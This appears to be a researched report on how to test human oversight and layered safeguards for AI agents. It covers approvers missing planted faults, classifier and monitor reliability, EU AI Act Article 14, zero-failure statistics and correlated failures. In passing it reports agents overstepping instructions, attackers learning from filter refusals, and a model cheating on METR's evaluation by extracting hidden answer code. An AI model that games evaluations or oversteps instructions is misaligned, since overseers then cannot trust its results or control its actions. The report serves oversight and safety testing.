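Research on human oversight consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Recent experiments with agents also use artificial tasks, but some show at which step people fail.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people write short Python programs with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks. In two of them, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). The table shows how far participants got.

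| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Nearly all participants checked something, but they most often missed defects because their checks were too general. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants fixed this defect in 75% of cases and the hardest one in only 8%, so a detection rate means little without a description of the defects.

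Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the program met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 17% for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds for refunds, the company should favor approvers who know about fraud and the refund policy over those who are only familiar with the software.

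After the first three tasks, participants saw how their programs had done. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the gain.

A better display helped people find an agent's errors faster but hardly changed their accuracy, according to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The better display, built later, spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When people using it missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display. Those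 who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

These samples are small, so a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. Still, a company that judged the new display by speed and user confidence would have considered it a success.

### Approving actions one by one

An approver usually sees a single proposed action rather than a finished piece of work. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of travel, email and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, including seven that nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

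People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a user can welcome a suggestion. For example, 88% allowed a phone call to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, the approval rate for unrequested actions was 32%.

Reducing the number of approval requests did not improve people's decisions. In a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions by itself and referred the other ten to people. Seven of those ten were unrequested, and people approved 46% of them. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Comparisons with this third group are less reliable, because its members' own rules determined which actions they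 saw, and Yan recruited some of them later, without random assignment. All three groups reported a high degree of control.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment with a more clear-cut error. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation was about. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

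An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so adding a tester after the classifier would have raised the total to 943.

There are reasons to doubt the exact figures. Anthropic sells the product and used the results to justify replacing human approval with the classifier by default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it did not, the people who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early, for example by clicking faster. The classifier is also not always so reliable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and advises against using it in place of careful human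 review for high-stakes infrastructure.

### Approvals and interruptions in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, having earlier published a figure of 93%. When the agent presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may read plans more carefully, but plans also leave more room for disagreement than routine commands do.

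The 97% covers only the permission requests that users see. About half of users of the command-line version have written rules that let certain commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". These answers are self-reported, and the share who say they read carefully is far higher than the share of Anthropic's testers who caught the dangerous command.

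Even a careful reviewer may not learn enough from an approval request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script. Similarly, someone approving refunds might see the amount but not where the money will go.

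In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 69% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. Another Anthropic study measured how often users actually do. According to The Decoder, it found that new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share passes 40% after 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may be approving fewer actions in advance and supervising the agent as it runs instead. But users may interrupt only to add a detail they forgot, and the count leaves out every bad action that nobody interrupted.

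### Telling attention from habit

If nearly all requests are good, we would expect a careful approver to have a high approval rate. Suppose 1,000 refund requests reach the approver and 20 of them are bad.

| | Careful approver | Careless approver |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests rejected | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Good requests rejected | 10 of 980 | 30 of 980 |
| Overall approval rate | 97% | 97% |

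In general, if a share *b* of requests is bad, and the approver rejects a share *d* of the bad ones and *f* of the good ones, then:

*approval rate = 1 − bd − (1 − b)f*

The company wants to know *d*, but when *b* is small, *d* has almost no effect on the approval rate. If *b* is 2% and *f* is 1%, the approval rate rises only from 97.0% to 98.8% when *d* falls from 100% to 10%.

Planted errors solve this problem because the company knows in advance which requests are bad. It can add fictitious refunds with known faults to the approver's queue and count how many the approver rejects. It can also add fictitious good refunds to estimate *f*, which reveals whether an approver has a high detection rate because they reject almost everything. Airports test security staff the same way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

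For the result to apply to ordinary work, the planted refunds have to resemble real ones and arrive at every stage of a shift, including the busiest hour. The payment tool must cancel any that the approver lets through. Planted refunds should also be rare, because if recent failures sharpen attention, a queue full of planted errors will make approvers look more vigilant than they usually are. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

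A faulty refund planted to test the approver may go through for reasons other than inattention, so the tester should check whether the approver opened the customer's history, whether the history showed the fault, and whether the approver tried to reject the refund. The test also measures detection only for the kinds of fault planted, so an approver who catches every wrong bank account may still miss every duplicate refund.

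### How car makers test drivers

Car makers have long had to test whether people can take over from a machine. Their studies classify each participant's response to a critical situation as controllable or uncontrollable. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021) gives a safe takeover at the car's request as an example of a controllable event, and hitting a stationary object or highway barrier as an example of an uncontrollable one. A common rule requires 20 out of 20 participants to succeed.

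Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* describes a test-track study at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute. A Level 2 system steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must watch the road and take over when needed, even if the car gives no warning. The 39 participants had never used such a system. Twenty drove a Tesla with Autopilot, and 19 drove the same model manually. The experimenters told participants the purpose was to judge the car's use and comfort.

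Participants followed another car around the track for about half an hour. Then an assistant took a dummy obstacle out of a tent and placed it in their lane, and the car in front swerved around it at the last moment. Autopilot could not avoid the obstacle without the driver's help.

| Result | Autopilot | Manual driving |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who hit the obstacle | 3 of 20 | 0 of 19 |
| Drivers who came within one second of a collision | About half | None |
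| Average shortest time to collision | 1.3 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

The difference in collisions could be due to chance, but the difference in the time margin is too large for that. Part of it may come from following distance rather than inattention, because the experimenters set Autopilot to its shortest following distance while the manual drivers chose their own. Wiggerich set three pass criteria in advance. Autopilot met one, an average margin above one second, although about half of its drivers fell below that. It failed the other two, which required that no driver hit the obstacle and that an observer in the car rate no driver's reaction as dangerous.

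Untrained participants are important because most people who buy the car will be untrained too. A professional test driver knows how the system fails and expects it to. Even an ordinary driver is surprised only once, so each participant met the obstacle a single time. Simulators can repeat dangerous situations exactly and without risk, but drivers who know they cannot be hurt may behave differently. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) tells developers to consider whether the venue suits the test, protect inexperienced participants on tracks and roads, and recruit a representative sample.

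The refund company can copy the cover story, the hidden event, the comparison group and the criteria fixed in advance. Other features transfer poorly to office software. A driver who looks up will recognize an obstacle in the road, but a fraudulent refund can look just like an honest one. A driver can brake directly, while an approver's rejection has to pass through software. The driver also learns the outcome within seconds, but an approver may never hear that a refund was fraudulent. Half an hour on a track also cannot show how someone will work after three months of nearly perfect requests, which is why Cao and colleagues want developers to look for misuse and loss of skill after a car goes on sale.

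### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 also lists what these people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and most of the items on that list can be turned into tests.

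| The overseer must be able to | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Plant faults of several kinds and count how many the overseer notices |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely too heavily on the system | Plant wrong recommendations and count how many the overseer accepts |
| Interpret the output correctly | Ask what will happen if the overseer approves |
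| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reject an action and check that it has no effect |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | Run a stop test with the overseer at the controls |

The second test measures reliance, although the law refers to awareness. A person can be aware of over-reliance and still approve the wrong refund. The words "effectively", "appropriate" and "proportionate" are harder to test because Article 14 sets no detection rate or time limit. A provider could supply a clear screen and a working stop button and argue that it had met the requirement, even if overseers caught only one error in seven.

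These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The European leasing federation Leaseurope says the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says the delay is meant to allow time for technical standards and guidelines, which could supply some of the missing numbers. Stand-alone high-risk systems include those for employment screening and credit scoring, but probably not an ordinary retailer's refund agent.

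### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as reliably spotting an algorithm's mistakes. In Green's view, the promise of oversight therefore makes faulty systems look acceptable without correcting them, and lets vendors and agencies shift the blame for errors to the human overseer. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the decision.

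The refund company could make the same mistake. Its managers might reject an agent that proposes bad refunds in 2% of cases, but accept it if a person has to approve the large ones. If that person approves everything, the risk is unchanged, but they can now be blamed for bad refunds because the log records their approval.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to assess an agent's actions while the system runs, because nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions in advance and test them. This shows that human supervision is needed, but not that people can provide it.

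A stronger reply is that poor results may reflect poor design. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study improved markedly after seeing their earlier results, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands. Perhaps people supervise better when they face fewer, more meaningful decisions and learn how those turned out. But participants in Yan's study faced fewer decisions and did not make better ones, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' new display mainly increased speed and confidence. A redesign therefore needs to meet the same standard of evidence as the original design.

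The experiments support Green's first step most clearly for long runs of routine approvals. They are weaker evidence about a specialist with time to investigate a few suspicious cases. The company could test that alternative by giving approvers fewer cases, the customer's full history and regular feedback, and planting the same kinds of bad refund before and after the change. Until the results improve, it should base its loss estimates on the measured rejection rate. If approvers reject 14 of 100 planted refunds, the company should assume that 86 of every 100 similar bad refunds above $500 will be paid.

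## How low a failure rate can successful tests demonstrate?

The refund company claims that at most one stop command in 1,000 fails. A tester runs the full stop test 100 times, and the agent reaches a safe state every time. But a control that fails on average once in 50 commands would also pass all 100 trials about 13% of the time. To judge the company's claim, the tester has to work out which failure rates the 100 successes rule out.

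### The zero-failure bound

If each stop command fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* trials succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the luckier a clean result would be. The tester can find the failure rate at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

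*p ≈ 3/n*

After 100 trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3%, or 30 times the rate the company claims.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 19 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 99.9999% | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

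The company's claim corresponds to a success rate of 99.9%. If each trial takes five minutes, including the wait for leftover payments, 2,995 trials will occupy one test installation for about ten days. Testing a claim of one failure in a million would occupy it for 28 years.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a test of this length would produce at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the limit. That chance also depends on what people knew about the system before the test.

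Some industries require more confidence. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that it takes about 4,600 trials without a failure to show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 1,000, and about 46,000 to show that it is no higher than one in 10,000. They report that such a test was feasible for the software-based protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

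By the same formula, the outside program that ended all 120 runs containing a halt notice could still fail up to 2.5% of the time. The single refusal by the simulated refund limit rules out only failure rates above 95%.

### Why car makers test 20 drivers

The car industry's rule that 20 out of 20 participants must handle a critical situation is based on the same calculation. If only 85% of drivers could handle it, 20 randomly chosen drivers would all succeed with probability 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%. That is below 5%, so 20 successes support the claim that at least 85% of drivers can control the car. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces*, by researchers at BMW, points out that 19 would be enough.

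A success rate of 85% still allows 15 drivers in 100 to fail. Demonstrating 90% takes 29 successes, and the BMW researchers consider studies with more than 100 participants impractical. For higher rates, they recommend that experts assess the design against guidelines. Experts may find faults that a small study misses, but their approval does not show that 99% of drivers would succeed.

If one participant fails, the sample has to be 30 to support the claim that at least 85% of drivers can control the car, and if two fail it has to be 40. The researchers suggest planning for 59, which allows four failures, because someone may fail for an irrelevant reason such as misunderstanding a question. They warn against adding participants after a disappointing result. If experimenters test 20 people and add ten more whenever exactly one fails, a car that exactly 85% of drivers can control has a 6.6%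 chance of passing, compared with 3.9% if they always stop at 20.

The share of successes in a sample also overstates what the sample proves. A US guideline on driver distraction requires 21 of 24 participants to meet its criteria. That is 87.5% of the sample, but it supports only the claim that at least roughly 70% of drivers would meet them.

The refund company can apply the same arithmetic to its human approvers. If one approver rejects all 20 planted bad refunds, the result supports a detection rate of at least 86%, but only for that person and that kind of refund. To make a claim about approvers in general, the company needs to test more of them.

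### The assumptions behind the calculation

The bound is only as good as four assumptions about the trials.

*The trials are independent.* Suppose the tester reaches 3,000 trials by repeating 30 situations 100 times each. If the stop control always behaves the same way in a given situation, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper limit is 9.5% instead of 0.1%.

*The cases represent real use.* The stop control might fail in 10% of commands at full load and never otherwise. If 5% of real commands come at full load, the overall failure rate is 0.5%, five times what the company claims. A test under light load would find no failures, while a test only at full load would suggest a rate of 10%. Myers and Saigol (2020), in *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, deal with this by estimating how often each kind of situation occurs on the road.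 A tester can then study the difficult situations more heavily and weight the results by their frequency in use:

*overall failure rate = sum of (share of real use × failure rate in that situation)*

Myers and Saigol also set some rules that a vehicle must never break, and one violation of these is enough to fail it.

*The system stays the same.* If trial 2,000 fails and an engineer repairs the fault, the tester can't just continue to trial 2,995, because the repair may have introduced a worse fault. Littlewood and colleagues recommend treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the trials since the last repair. Updating the agent after release raises the same problem.

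The calculated upper limit on the failure rate assumes that the scoring is correct. If the tester's software overlooks half of all failures, the true limit is twice the calculated one. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing makes very long simulated tests possible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the scoring then matter more than the number of trials. For example, three million simulated stops are poor evidence if the simulated payment service never delays an order.

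### Inputs chosen by an attacker

Fraudsters do not send a representative sample of messages. Suppose the refund agent's filter misses one in 1,000 fraudulent messages in a test collection. An attacker who sends random messages from that collection has a 63% chance of getting at least one through in 1,000 attempts, and a 95% chance in 2,995. A competent attacker will need fewer attempts, because each refusal helps them write the next message. After one success, they can reuse the message that worked, and the filter's failure rate against them may rise from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

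No number of ordinary messages can put a limit on this rate. A test against attackers instead supports the claim that people with stated skills, knowledge and access found no way through in a stated number of attempts. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for layered safeguards on generative AI, for example, defines its attacker as one who can vary messages and sessions and learn from the replies, but who has a limited rate of queries and cannot alter the system's code. If the company relies on such a result, it needs to enforce the same limit on attempts when the agent is in use.

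### When failures must be extremely rare

Civil aviation has long asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours from some equipment. This target is reasonable for a large fleet. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

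*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

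Removing bugs during testing does not shorten the required testing time enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear early, so each later bug takes longer to find, and removing it lowers the failure rate by less.

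Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking how long a system will keep working after a clean test. For an observer with no other knowledge, they calculate:

*chance of working for another t hours = t₀ / (t₀ + t)*

Here *t₀* is the number of hours the system has already run without failure. After 1,000 such hours, it has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, a 9% chance of running another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of running another million.

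Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this kind of reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than people would take the same fleet about 11 billion miles, or 500 years, because a small difference between two rates is much harder to establish.

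These numbers depend heavily on how often a system has to act and how quickly engineers can test it. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could reach the aviation target. Flight control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time over real operation. A stop control receives few commands, but each trial takes minutes because the tester has to wait for queued payments.

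There is therefore no single limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that others had credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, when they had meant only that each claim needs a certain amount of evidence, which may or may not be affordable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, agrees that measuring reliability will be impractical for some software, but shows that it is possible in at least one meaningful case. Ashmore warns that developers who only follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk.

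### Using evidence from before the test

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. A supplier may have built similar controls, or a mathematical proof may cover part of the code. This evidence can reduce the number of trials needed, but often by less than people expect.

If a supplier's last ten stop controls all met their targets and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one will succeed at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of past successes. Here that is 11/12, or 92%. They regard even this as optimistic, because the new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter.

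Bayesian statistics can combine such beliefs with test results. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. *Conservative Bayesian methods* need only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. The assessor then calculates with the least favourable probabilities that fit those beliefs.

Suppose engineers have studied the short conventional program that withdraws the refund agent's payment permission. They are 90% confident that it contains no fault that could make a stop fail, and have no opinion about how bad it is otherwise. The least favourable assumption is that a faulty program fails just over once in 1,000 commands, because a program that barely misses the target is the hardest to expose. After *n* clean trials, the confidence that the program meets the target is at least:

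*0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)*

This reaches 95% after 747 trials, about a quarter of the 2,995 needed without the prior belief. If the engineers' prior belief had been 50%, they would have needed 2,943 trials.

How much testing can raise confidence depends heavily on exactly what the engineers believe beforehand. If they are 90% confident only that the program fails *at most once in 1,000 commands*, the least favourable assumption is that a good program fails at exactly that rate and a bad one fails only slightly more often. Failure-free trials can't distinguish the two, so confidence stays at 90% however many are run.

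This is why Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that assessors should pay attention to the "probability of perfection", the chance that a program has no relevant fault. Proofs and careful reviews are evidence that a program has no such fault, not evidence of a particular failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini added that hardly anyone records how often a supposedly proven property turns out to be false, so the engineers' 90% also needs support.

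The method suits an enforced stop, which can depend on a few hundred lines of conventional code. It is of little use for a cooperative stop, because nobody has good grounds to believe that a language model will obey every request.

### Splitting the function to save tests

Testing parts of a function separately also reduces the work. Suppose the refund company wants to cover 20 languages, 50 kinds of complaint, 10 payment amounts and 4 approval states. Testing every combination takes 40,000 runs. If language and complaint affect only how the model reads a message, while amount and approval affect only the payment tool, the company can test 1,000 combinations of the first pair and 40 of the second, or 1,040 in all.

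Engineers working on automated motorway driving estimated how many tests they could avoid in nine traffic scenarios by splitting the driving function into layers such as perception, prediction, planning and execution. Splitting helps because some factors directly affect only some layers. The position of the sun, for example, can affect what the cameras detect but has no direct effect on how the car carries out a planned turn. With the function split, covering every combination of values for any three factors would take about 50,000 tests instead of 6.8 million. Covering every combination for any ten factors would take 31 trillion instead of 670 trillion, which is still far too many to run.

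The estimate depends on assumed factors and values. Part of the saving also comes from assuming that simpler parts need less thorough coverage, which the engineers had no failure data to confirm. They did not settle whether separate tests can fully replace tests of the whole car.

The saving is legitimate only if engineers assign each factor to every part it affects, and if passing the tests of the parts is enough to make the whole function safe. The first condition is easy to get wrong. A German customer may write a thousand as "1.000". If the agent copies this text into a payment order, the limit check might read it as one while the payment service reads it as a thousand. Language then affects the payment tool, but none of the 1,040 tests combines a German message with a large payment.

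Covering every combination also does not yield a failure rate, because the rate depends on how often each combination occurs and how often the system fails when that combination recurs.

### Do safeguards multiply?

The company could combine several fairly good safeguards instead of proving that one is nearly perfect. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that extremely high safety usually requires such layers, an approach called defence in depth. Two fraud filters that each miss 5% of fraudulent messages would together miss only 0.25%, provided that one filter's misses are independent of the other's.

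Multiplication is correct only if a miss by one filter makes a miss by the other no more likely. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely even when separate teams build the two. Some inputs are harder than others. Let the difficulty *θ* of an input be the chance that a filter built for the task will miss it. Two separately built filters both miss that input with probability *θ*². Averaging over all inputs gives:

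*average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ*

The joint failure rate is therefore the product of the two average rates plus the variance of difficulty. Multiplying the average rates alone leaves out the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, all the misses might fall on a tenth of fraudulent messages, perhaps those with forged receipts, and each filter might miss half of these. Each filter still misses 5% overall, but a quarter of the messages in that tenth get past both filters, which is 2.5% of all fraudulent messages. In the formula, the product of the averages is 0.25% and the variance contributes the other 2.25%.

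| Filters | Share missed by all, if every message is equally hard | Share missed by all, if the misses fall on a tenth of messages |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 1.25% |

In the right-hand column, it would take six filters to get below the 0.25% that the company expected from two.

The situation is worse if some inputs defeat every filter. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness or face the same hard case. If all the filters run on one server that is down 1% of the time, adding filters cannot bring the joint failure rate below 1%. *SAGE* proves a general version of this limit and describes independence as "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact".

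Safeguards can also fail together less often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to safeguards developed by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. A covariance then replaces the variance, and it can be negative. If the frauds with the most convincing wording tend to involve large sums, a payment limit will catch many of the cases that a text filter misses.

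### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Designers of critical software once hoped that if several teams wrote the same program, the versions would fail independently and a vote among their outputs would catch the errors. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Leveson, a safety engineer, later developed STPA.

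Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct answers more than 99.9% of the time.

Two or more programs nevertheless failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed. The common faults the experimenters examined involved students from both universities, so sharing a university did not explain the overlap. Several students made the same geometry mistakes. For instance, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than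 one forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero.

Knight and Leveson caution that they tested versions of one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They rejected the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, but did not conclude that voting among versions is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. It used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault was again geometric. In all three languages, there were programs that drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle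 containing them, and many programs made this mistake.

Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all individual failures, so much of the gain comes from outvoting it. The worst groups of three failed 419 times, because at least two of their members shared a fault.

### AI models and filters that fail together

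Models from different companies learn from similar data, so they may fail on the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. A company that buys better models from several suppliers may therefore get less independence than it expects.

Models can share enough errors to make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed correct answers that some models had given.

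Correlated errors also affect the scoring of tests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A tester who accepts a stop trial as successful because nine models agree therefore has much weaker evidence than nine independent judgments would provide.

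For safeguards, the causes of joint failures are harder to establish. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several defences against attempts to make a model break its rules. The two that failed together most often were detectors reading the same network at different depths. Their correlation was only slightly higher than the study's baseline, though, so their shared design may have contributed little. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which studied rule-based and AI checks on agents' actions, also could not separate the effect of shared mechanisms from that of hard inputs. The cause matters because replacing one detector with a different kind helps if shared design causes the joint failures, but may do little if the inputs are hard for every kind.

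A human and a classifier can also miss the same dangerous commands. In Anthropic's experiment with such commands, the human testers rejected 143 of 1,053 and the classifier missed 116. If their failures had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught six. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

When failures are rare, it would be dangerous for the company to test its safeguards for independence once and multiply their failure rates from then on, for reasons Butler and Finelli explain. Three versions of a program might each fail once in 10,000 hours, with two or more failing together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions are independent. They would then multiply the rates and expect about three joint failures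 in 100 million hours, a rate more than 300 times too low.

A safer approach is to run both fraud filters on the same fraudulent messages and count the messages that pass both. The zero-failure bound then applies to the pair. To support a joint miss rate of 0.25%, the company needs 1,197 representative fraudulent messages with no joint miss. If it can collect only 300, again with no joint miss, it can claim a joint miss rate of only about 1%, even if multiplying the filters' separate rates gives a much smaller number.

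## Do test results hold in real use, and for how long?

The limits a tester calculates from clean trials hold only if the test cases represent real use and the system stays the same. Both conditions are hard to meet with the refund agent. Its test customers differ from real ones, and the language model may be able to detect the difference. After release, the model's supplier and the company's engineers keep changing parts of the system.

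### The same model under different test settings

In the company's tests, every customer writes in complete sentences and the payment service responds immediately. An agent that pays correctly in these tests may pay twice in real use if the service takes 40 seconds to respond and the agent sends the payment order again.

Several measurements from 2026 show how much a model's score can change when only the test changes. On the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the benchmark's official software and 38.3% when OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One setting lets the model keep its earlier reasoning. The other, compaction, shortens a long history. By Summer Yue's account, compaction made an email agent lose its instruction to ask before acting. A setting that helps a model solve puzzles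 may therefore weaken a safeguard, so the company should test for both effects. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The scoring rule can matter even more. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek (2026). METR does not consider its test reliable at the higher figure. It also thinks the prompts in the test software can affect how often a model cheats.

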